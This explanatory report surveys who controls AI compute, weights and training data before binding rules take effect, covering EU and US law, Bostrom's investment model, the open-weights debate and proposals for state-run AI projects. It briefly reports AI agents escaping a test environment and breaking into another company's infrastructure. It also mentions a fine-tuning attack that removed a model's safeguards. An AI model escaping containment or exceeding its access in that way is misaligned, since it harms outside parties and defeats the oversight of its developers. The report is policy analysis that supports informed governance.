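# Who controls AI compute, model weights and training data before binding rules apply

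## The three assets and the rules that do not yet bind their holders

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on three assets: training data, compute and model weights. Training data includes text, images, code, user records, the outputs of other models and practice tasks. Developers train a model on this data using compute, meaning chips, data centres and the power to run them. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that the model has learned. Anyone who has that file and enough compute can run the model.

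Governments have begun to write rules for the companies that hold these assets, but as of December 2026 much of that law consists of bills, promises, and laws that have not yet taken effect. Here, a binding rule is a legal duty in force that an authority can enforce against the holder of an asset. The interval is the time before such a rule applies to a given asset in a given place. During the interval, the holder decides what happens to the asset, within the limits of ordinary law. People disagree about who should have that power. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, groups the possible answers into three: private owners under property and contract, a state that imposes rules, or a community that pools a resource and writes its own rules for it, as the members of a fishery or an irrigation district do.

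### Chips, files and copies

Compute is the easiest of the three to police. A chip sits in one place, an inspector can count it, and a customs officer can stop it at a border. Compute is also what economists call a rival good, because an hour of chip time that one customer uses is unavailable to others. Garrido-Merchán puts frontier compute at the highly rival end of the scale. Officials do count chips by the unit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The figures come from licensing records that the chair of a congressional committee released in November. The count has gaps. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped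 supply restricted chips to China. But even an incomplete count like this is hard to imagine for model weights or training data.

Weights are a file, and its size follows from two numbers:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's weights are stored as a file of learned numbers, called parameters, and the file's size depends on how many bits record each one. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte. At 16 bits it takes up 2 terabytes, and at 4 bits, a compression that usually reduces quality somewhat, it takes up half a terabyte. An ordinary portable drive holds a terabyte, and a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second moves that much in about 13 minutes. Because copying leaves the original intact, a developer whose weights leak can go on using them, but it can no longer keep them from anyone else.

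Someone who steals or downloads the file can't use it without compute. To run the trillion-parameter model at a useful speed, an operator has to keep the whole terabyte of weights in fast memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a typical server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough for the weights and some working space. One such server is a lot of hardware for a household but very little for a company or a state.

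Training data also consists of files, and copying does not diminish it either. But a single collection may contain the work of millions of authors, so the company holding a copy seldom owns the rights to everything in it. A clean, well-documented collection is also worth far more than a raw one. Garrido-Merchán, following Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom's work on knowledge as a shared resource, points out that curating a dataset, hosting it and defending its licence take labour and money, even though reading it uses up nothing. Some data also keeps arriving, so a rival who copied last year's user records from a popular app does not have this year's.

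### Four kinds of control

Control means the practical power to use an asset, direct its use or deny it to others, and it is often separate from legal ownership. Suppose an investment fund *owns* a data centre's building and chips. An operating company runs the site and *possesses* the hardware, because its staff have physical access to it. An AI developer has rented the whole capacity for five years, and its engineers *direct the use* of the chips by deciding which models to train there. Several parties have some power to *deny* that use. The operator can lock the developer's account, the electricity company can cut the supply, and a government can forbid the operator to serve a foreign customer.

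A developer that puts its weights on leased machines still owns the file, but the file sits in the operator's building. When the lease ends, the developer can take its weights elsewhere, and the chips stay with the operator. If a technician has copied the drive during the lease and the encryption fails, two parties have the model, and no clause in the lease restores the developer's power to deny others access to it.

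These distinctions have already caused legal problems. Export controls are powers to forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The American controls on chips mainly covered shipments, and therefore possession, so Chinese AI developers could rent computing power on restricted chips in data centres outside China. They directed the chips without owning or holding them. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address the gap.

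Holders also divide these powers deliberately. Under hosted access, customers use a model on the holder's servers, and the holder can cut them off. An open-weight release gives possession to anyone who downloads the file. Garrido-Merchán counts the choice between the two as an instrument of governance, drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that technical architecture regulates conduct much as law does. A company that puts its model behind an interface sets a rule, without a legislative vote, about who may use it.

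### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in writing binding duties for model developers. Its AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models (models that can serve many uses) to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the separate duties for "high-risk" systems (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

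In the United States, the binding rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, come from the states. California's SB 53 requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois have since replicated it, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). A California executive order directs a state agency to recommend amendments to the reporting rules, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* makes its own proposals for those rules. The federal government has produced bills and a voluntary accord. The EU is still looking for partners for a global pact, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

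| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Movement since October |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more on safety incidents, Uuk reports |
| The same duties, for models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Extra time until 2 August 2027, under Article 111(3) of the Act | None |
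| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | None; Legal 500 gave these dates on 20 November |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Amendments under discussion |
| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, its own version | New York's law starts on 1 January 2027; Illinois has passed its law | None |
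| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A bill in the House, without legal force | A co-author is reworking it, Lau and colleagues report |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, since 29 September 2026 | Still voluntary |
| Treaty on who may hold these assets | None | The EU has renewed its push for a global pact |

The European Commission has considerable powers on paper, but so far it has mostly requested information. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission was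 reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) cautions that a request does not establish a breach. In November three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders to demand that the remaining powers be used, from evaluations up to market removal and fines. According to Uuk's summary, they also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

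The Omnibus attributes the postponement of the high-risk duties partly to delays in setting up national authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission of their single point of contact, a step due in August 2025. A new European ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material did take effect on time, on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban restricts what a system may produce but does not regulate the holding of model weights.

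The AI Act addresses the custody of weights by requiring providers of models with "systemic risk", the class with the heaviest duties, to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats. The Act applies to models that a provider has placed on the EU market, but LawAI considers its application to a model that a company uses only internally "less certain". This question arose in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The model chiefly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident anyway, but LawAI considers the more natural legal trigger for doing so to be a second model involved, which OpenAI had released publicly on 9 July. If only the internal model had been involved, a provider that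 read the Act narrowly might not have reported the incident.

The EU and California also treat the theft of weights differently. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts or companies, list copying weights out of a secure environment as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach that providers should report. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of frontier weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. In many cases, a Californian company would therefore not have to report to the state that a foreign government had stolen its weights.

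### The Accord, the bill and the election

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies should establish. Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

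The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also sets no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that several of those who came to the White House that day did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. Microsoft and Amazon both rent out computing power on a very large scale, so the accord lacks two important holders of compute. All four layers concern how a company monitors its own models, so a signatory could keep every promise and still buy as many chips as it can afford, publish its weights or keep them private.

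The FRONTIER Act would go further. Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the original co-sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill includes risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, in tiers that depend on the developer's size. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use would cover the unreleased models whose position under European law is doubtful.

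A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Another, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. By Crowell & Moring's account, all these bills restrict what a holder may do with a model but don't change who owns it.

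A federal law could also remove binding rules. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, which aimed its heaviest duties at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For three years, the draft would also have displaced state laws on how developers build models. Trahan's office said these included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Training data in California would again have lacked a binding rule.

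That outcome now looks unlikely. In the 3 November elections, the Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it displaces only weaker state laws, and is adding disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, Lau and colleagues write. He had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

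The new Democratic majorities are large but still too small to pass a contested law alone. A Senate minority can block most bills with a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone is present, which leaves the Democrats 31 and 11 short. Trump has opposed binding AI safety mandates and keeps the veto until January 2029. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) adds that the administration's existing measures survive the election, including a June executive order for a voluntary framework with frontier developers.

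National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects oversight to come first and says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. Companies can decline that request, but from January the committee leaders will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding.

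Chip exports are the most likely exception to the gridlock. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one text in circulation would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. If it passes, the first new federal statute on any of the three assets will cover compute sold or rented across a border.

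No treaty fills the gap. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not settle who may hold chips or weights. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing a wider agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, hoping that an electoral defeat has made Washington easier to persuade, though the Commission's president says this will take time.

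### Where the interval ends, and what applies until then

A developer with servers in Texas and customers in Paris has until August 2027 to meet the European duties for a general-purpose model that it put on the EU market in 2024. This extra time, which lawyers call grandfathering, may also reward those who acquire early. For a model launched there this September, the developer must meet the duties now, including the summary of training content. It may have no duties for a third model, used only by its own staff, until that model is released. Nothing in the table limits how many chips the developer may own in Texas, so the interval before binding rules has no end date for domestic ownership of compute. SB 53 uses compute only to decide which models it covers, namely those that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train.

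General law applies in the meantime. Contract law governs data-centre leases and customer accounts. Someone who copies weights without permission may break trade-secret and computer-crime law, authors can sue over the use of their work in training, and competition authorities can examine a merger that would combine two developers' chips and models. State attorneys general pursue AI companies under ordinary consumer-protection and privacy statutes, and WilmerHale expects more such cases now that Democrats have taken five of those offices from Republicans. On 23 November the Commerce Department, without needing an AI statute, put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods.

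Much of this older law protects the current holder, though. A company can go to the police if someone steals its weights, and a court will enforce a five-year data centre lease for whoever signed first. Where no AI rule covers an asset, the state still enforces existing property rights and contracts, so anyone who thinks someone else should hold the asset has to buy it, bargain for it or wait for new legislation.

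## The case for private ownership, competition and published weights

Many people in the industry think the present owners should keep the assets while legislatures debate rules. They argue that rival companies make different bets about what is safe and what customers want, and that customers, engineers and investors can leave a company that bets badly. If one government took over early, its choices about what to build and who may use it would apply to everyone, and no competing project would exist to reveal the bad ones. They also argue that private investors have so far been willing to finance the frontier developers, whereas taxpayers would have to fund a state project.

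In Washington, the argument against slowing down is largely about China. Vice-President J.D. Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. On that view, a slowdown that bound only American companies would shrink their lead without slowing Chinese programmes. But the same premise can support other policies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, quotes Vance's warning in a post Anthropic published on 27 July 2026 and concludes that the United States should stop selling powerful chips to China and make safety tests mandatory for all sufficiently capable models.

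### A company that anyone can buy into

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a detailed case for private ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Bostrom would have companies develop it under rules set by a government, while people and states worldwide buy shares in those companies. He calls this "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold the view with great conviction.

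His main example is a single American corporation with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, with some of the 1,000-vote shares reserved for founders. Even a rival state could invest, perhaps up to 20% of the company.

Bostrom prefers a widely owned private company to a new international body because courts and investors already know how property rights work. Wide shareholding would also give influential people in many countries a personal reason to oppose a seizure of the company. Rival governments could profit from AI they had not built, which might make them a little less desperate to race.

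He also argues that the arrangement would be fairer than nationalisation, and he measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one person holds everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people hold equal stakes and everyone else holds nothing, then:

Gini = 1 − *p*

Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that global share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, which is also very unequal, but slightly less so.

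The comparison is more informative about profits than about control. Suppose that 1% of the shares in Bostrom's example carried 1,000 votes each and the other 99% carried one. The owners of that 1% would cast about 91% of the votes. Millions of people could then receive dividends while a handful decided what to do with the weights. Bostrom notes that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, although anyone can buy their shares.

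To protect investors against the host government, Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries and giving foreign states a collective power to shut them down. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages. The machines would run only as long as at least four messages arrived, so stopping them would take six countries acting together. The host government would keep its power to regulate the company and even to halt development. Bostrom calls this a "dual veto", since company and government could each obstruct the other. He contrasts it with the Manhattan Project, the secret American atomic bomb programme, which Harry Truman, then vice-president, did not know about until Franklin Roosevelt died.

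Bostrom doesn't expect regulation alone to keep up if AI advances very quickly. Much would then depend on the judgement of whoever held the key positions, so he suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials placed inside the company.

Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, collects objections to the proposal. One is that the United States may be unable to credibly promise never to seize the company. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely the model is, not how desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country's financial commitments. But a government that pays its bondholders might still seize a company that had become central to national security, and Bostrom's paper lists reasons why AI companies would be tempting targets. The computer engineer Wei Dai objects that the model rewards laboratory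 leaders and early investors for having increased the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom answers that it might be bad to punish people financially after the fact for following existing incentives, though he would accept higher taxes, short of rates near 100%.

### What competition checks

Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or several should develop AGI. Several companies can check one another in some respects. If a supplier raises prices or locks a customer's account, the customer can go to a competitor, and a company that refuses to sell to a country has less leverage if another company will sell there.

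Competition limits what a company can charge or withhold, but it also makes caution less effective and commercially riskier. Bostrom points out that if one developer holds back a product because it seems harmful, another may sell it instead. A developer with a long lead can pause to test its safeguards, but one with a rival close behind may lose the race by doing so.

Publication could add to that pressure. In his earlier paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom warns that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win while using any safety method that causes delay or reduces performance. He is more favourable to openness about safety measures and goals.

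### The letter of July 2026

Advocates of published weights think that competition between a few closed companies still leaves them too much power. They made their case in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

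Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter of 24 July with 25 original signatories, among them Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. They argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on a published model without paying to train one, and that a customer running the model on its own machines keeps control of its data and isn't locked in to one provider. They say that a few closed models would become "single points of failure", which could be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They ask the government to widen access to compute, invest in shared datasets and avoid "premature restrictions". They also want targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying through distillation, without sweeping limits on the technique.

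In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) says Microsoft coordinated the letter and interprets it as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on safety grounds. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI. OpenAI joined after the first wave, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026). Anthropic declined to sign.

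The signatures are weak evidence of what these companies will do with their own weights, because the letter commits nobody to publish anything. OpenAI signed it and still sells access to models that it keeps closed. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* describes commercial interests on both sides. Open models widen the market for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of large developers, while Anthropic, like OpenAI, sells access to proprietary systems. The White House told Reuters in November that its support for open models was "clear and long-standing". According to The Straits Times, the administration supports them because they give start-ups cheaper and dependable options.

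Publishing weights matters more for countries that cannot train a frontier model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that governments and companies without advanced chips can download smaller models and adapt them on ordinary servers. If wealthy countries restrict the weights, users elsewhere must send their data to foreign providers or get around the restriction unofficially. Gomes grants that cheap hosted models make this dependence less expensive, but a foreign company still decides whether the service continues.

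### Whether small models catch up

Published weights spread power only if people with little hardware can get good results from them. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that these people will, because each extra dollar spent on compute improves a model less than the one before. A "meek" model is one trained or run on a small budget.

They judge a model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and they use a standard formula for how loss falls with compute:

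loss = 1070 × C<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The loss cannot fall below 1.7, no matter how much compute is used. Ten times as much compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.7 by about 30%.

Gundlach and colleagues then estimate that, each year, better chips give everyone 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. A developer with a fixed budget therefore gets about 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The largest developers also increase their spending about 3.6-fold a year, so their effective compute grows about 14-fold.

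Suppose both developers start by spending $1,000. After three years, the big spender pays about 45 times as much as the other for its model, and the formula puts its loss 0.20 lower. The gap peaks a few months later. After ten years, the big spender pays roughly $340 million and the other still pays $1,000, but the gap has shrunk to 0.09. After fifteen years, about $200 billion buys an advantage of only 0.03. The big spender never falls behind, but its lead shrinks because it gets close to the loss floor first and has little left to gain, while the small developer keeps approaching that floor.

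The timing of the peak depends heavily on the formula. A budget of $1,000 was enough for a leading model in about 2017, so the advantage over such a budget should have peaked around 2020. If the starting point is instead the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, the peak falls in the early to mid-2020s. An older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly with compute, delays the peak to about ten years after the start.

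People who only want to run a model should catch up faster. By one estimate, the price of a given level of performance falls at least ninefold a year. A user who can afford to run a model ten times larger gets one that took about a hundred times as much compute to train, and can eventually run the best model, but only if somebody has made it available.

The paper's evidence is mixed. In data from May 2025, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) to run had nearly caught up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For models with small training budgets, the gap seemed constant or growing, but the paper had to use parameter counts as a rough substitute for compute and calls the result inconclusive. A test also has a maximum score, so models can converge on it while their other abilities differ.

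#### Where the argument could fail

Gundlach and colleagues assume that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers also train models by trial and error on practice tasks, and on data that other models generate, so models can learn skills that the text doesn't contain. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds in those cases.

Small differences between models can also matter a great deal. If one model gets each step of a task right 80% of the time and another 70%, the first will finish a five-step task about 33% of the time and the second about 17%. Gundlach and colleagues find that the large developer's advantage lasts longer as the number of steps grows. In a contest such as a cyberattack, a slight edge might decide every round, and they cite research on board games in which the player with exponentially growing compute may keep increasing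 its lead.

The formula also assumes that both developers get the same improvements in algorithms, but AI-run research could change that. Suppose a leading developer's models discovered better training methods, and the company kept them secret and used them to build models that were even better at research. The small developer would then benefit only from cheaper chips. On the paper's figures, its distance from the floor would halve about every 13 years, compared with every 3.3 years when it also gets the better algorithms. If the new methods taught models skills beyond those in human text, the floor would no longer limit the leader's advantage, and a small lead could keep growing.

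Even if models converge, the years before that matter. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which large organisations are far ahead and rules can target them, but small groups can also accumulate power. A company that used its lead to buy chips or win military contracts would still have them after its competitors' models caught up. Gundlach and colleagues also see a risk in the spread of capability, since it could include the ability to design biological weapons.

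### Amodei's objection and the replies

Amodei thinks that publishing weights shifts power to whoever has the most chips instead of dispersing it. In an August post, summarised by Ma (2026) in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, he attributes AI's tendency to concentrate power to scaling laws. Two organisations may hold identical weights, but the one with more chips can run more copies or give each copy more time to work on a problem. Gundlach and colleagues compare the quality of individual models, so they could be right about quality and Amodei about power. He would rather rely on courts and on rules that constrain frontier companies, with a body similar to FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Most of those rules do not exist yet.

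He has a separate objection to publishing very capable weights. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a blanket ban on open models. But he worries that developers of more capable open models can hardly monitor use or maintain safeguards, and cannot withdraw the files later. In his main example, from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He therefore wants both open and closed models tested before release, though he admits that this would work only if China took part.

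The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* describes a case from the same month. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first used a closed commercial model, whose safeguards blocked the work. Its staff then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that nobody could withdraw.

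That is good evidence about defense in cybersecurity, where a company can often repair a flaw and distribute the fix quickly, but it is little evidence about defense against a pandemic. The signatories do not discuss biology, and they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is a poor standard for a danger that could kill very many people the first time it appears.

Gomes instead argues that closed models are less secure than their supporters suppose. He cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own paid service to remove a model's safeguards by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, but it left OpenAI able to close the account or change the service, whereas the publisher of an open model has no such control over copies that others have downloaded. Gomes accepts that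 safeguards on open weights are easy to remove, and he proposes building the checks into the chips that run the models, with an international agency overseeing the system. His argument supports distributing weights widely while adding new controls on compute.

Amodei wants pre-release tests to determine which models are too dangerous to publish. But The Straits Times reports that over the summer, the Trump administration told leading developers it would not run its voluntary safety tests on open-weight models. For now, developers decide for themselves how much to test the models they want to publish.

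## The case for state direction or public ownership

Some people think companies should not decide how thoroughly to test a powerful model or who may use it. They make two kinds of proposal. Under state direction, a government decides what happens to the chips, weights and data, whoever owns them. Under public ownership, a government or a public fund holds shares in the companies. A government can do either without the other.

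### A government-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known argument for state direction in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the American government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He thought that by then companies would be close to building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and that officials would see it as a weapon.

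He thinks the risk of theft is enough to justify the project on its own. If China's intelligence service made stealing a model's weights its top priority, he doubts that any private company could stop it. Researchers would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and secure rooms to work in, and the data centres would need physical protection that only a state can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national project, claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier developers, though outsiders can't easily check this.

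Aschenbrenner bases his argument about command on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Private companies make components for them, but the United States never lets a company possess an assembled bomb. His plan would give AI companies a larger role, but he doesn't think a chief executive should have sole command of a military technology. He points out that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained elected governments' armies for hundreds of years. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

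He also doubts that rival companies would slow down together when a model showed worrying signs, or that regulators could keep up if the facts changed every week.

None of this requires literal nationalisation. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, who would deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The Senate might confirm the key officials. After the most dangerous period, companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber experience to build the 707 airliner.

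Private investors could keep their shares under this plan, but their votes would matter little, because the government would control the project's leadership and the military uses of its models. Aschenbrenner says hardly anyone has worked out what the checks and balances would be. He isn't confident that the government would manage safety well, only that leaving it to start-ups would be worse.

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have so far done better than his political ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his predictions as of 21 May, found that the developers had not merged, Congress had not spent the trillions he predicted and export controls had become looser. The review calls its verdict provisional because some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later. The White House accord of September left the companies in charge of their own models. Sen reports in *Trump Floats Potential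 US Government Stake in Nvidia?* that in October President Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers, though Aschenbrenner's joint venture would not require nationalisation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president might get a similar result by using existing emergency powers over industry to take up so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model.

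### One project or several

Aschenbrenner treats a merger as close to inevitable. The research organisation Forethought disagrees. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), it finds the effects of a merger very unclear but tentatively guesses that they would be bad overall.

A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies. But Forethought points out that competition also gives companies reasons to publish safety research and to look for faults in each other's systems. It adds that regulation could restrain the worst of the racing without a merger.

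Merging American AI projects could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Suppose American companies working separately would reach some dangerous level of capability six months before China. If pooling their chips got them there four months sooner, the United States would have ten months to stop and test. But if China responded by merging its own projects and saved eight months, the American lead would shrink to two months. Forethought adds that a merged project might be slow and bureaucratic, and that China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead.

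A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security. But it would also be a more attractive target, so attackers might try harder and start earlier. A very large project might also have so many staff and buildings that attackers would have more ways in than they would with several small projects.

Forethought worries mainly that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and none pushing it to sell its best models to the public. Officials have limited time, so they could work more closely with one project than with each of several companies, which Forethought thinks would make a coup easier. A charter could require the project to share its models and submit to oversight. Unlike pressure from rivals, though, a charter works only if the project obeys it, and Forethought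 asks what would make a very powerful project do so.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a government can protect several companies at once. If it can't, Aschenbrenner's argument from theft is very strong, because a careful developer gains little from its caution once someone has copied its weights. If it can, the government could order every developer to meet a high security standard, and pay for some of it, without putting them under one command. Forethought expects this would work but says its researchers are not security experts.

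The rising cost of training runs might force a merger anyway. Forethought replies that two projects can both survive as long as the total revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion a year, two developers with equal shares would each take in $125 billion.

Forethought also describes arrangements between the two extremes. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then pass models slightly behind the best to private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second design is still state direction, because an official could stop a training run, but the companies would keep their weights and their managers. Governments could also share a project,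 an idea Forethought explored in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), though it doesn't plan to continue most of that work.

### Half of every large AI company

Supporters of public ownership complain instead that a few people will get rich from something everyone helped to make. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that companies trained their models on the books, songs, photographs and conversations of millions of people, so the public should own part of the result. He introduced a bill to that effect on 18 June 2026.

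The bill would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in shares. According to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. The bill therefore covers big holders of compute as well as model developers. Covered companies would have 90 days to pay the tax and to separate any other lines of business from the AI business.

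The shares would go into a fund at the Treasury, under a seven-member commission. The president would nominate the members from a list drawn up by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One member would represent labour and another would be an expert in AI safety. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans and push for ones that help them.

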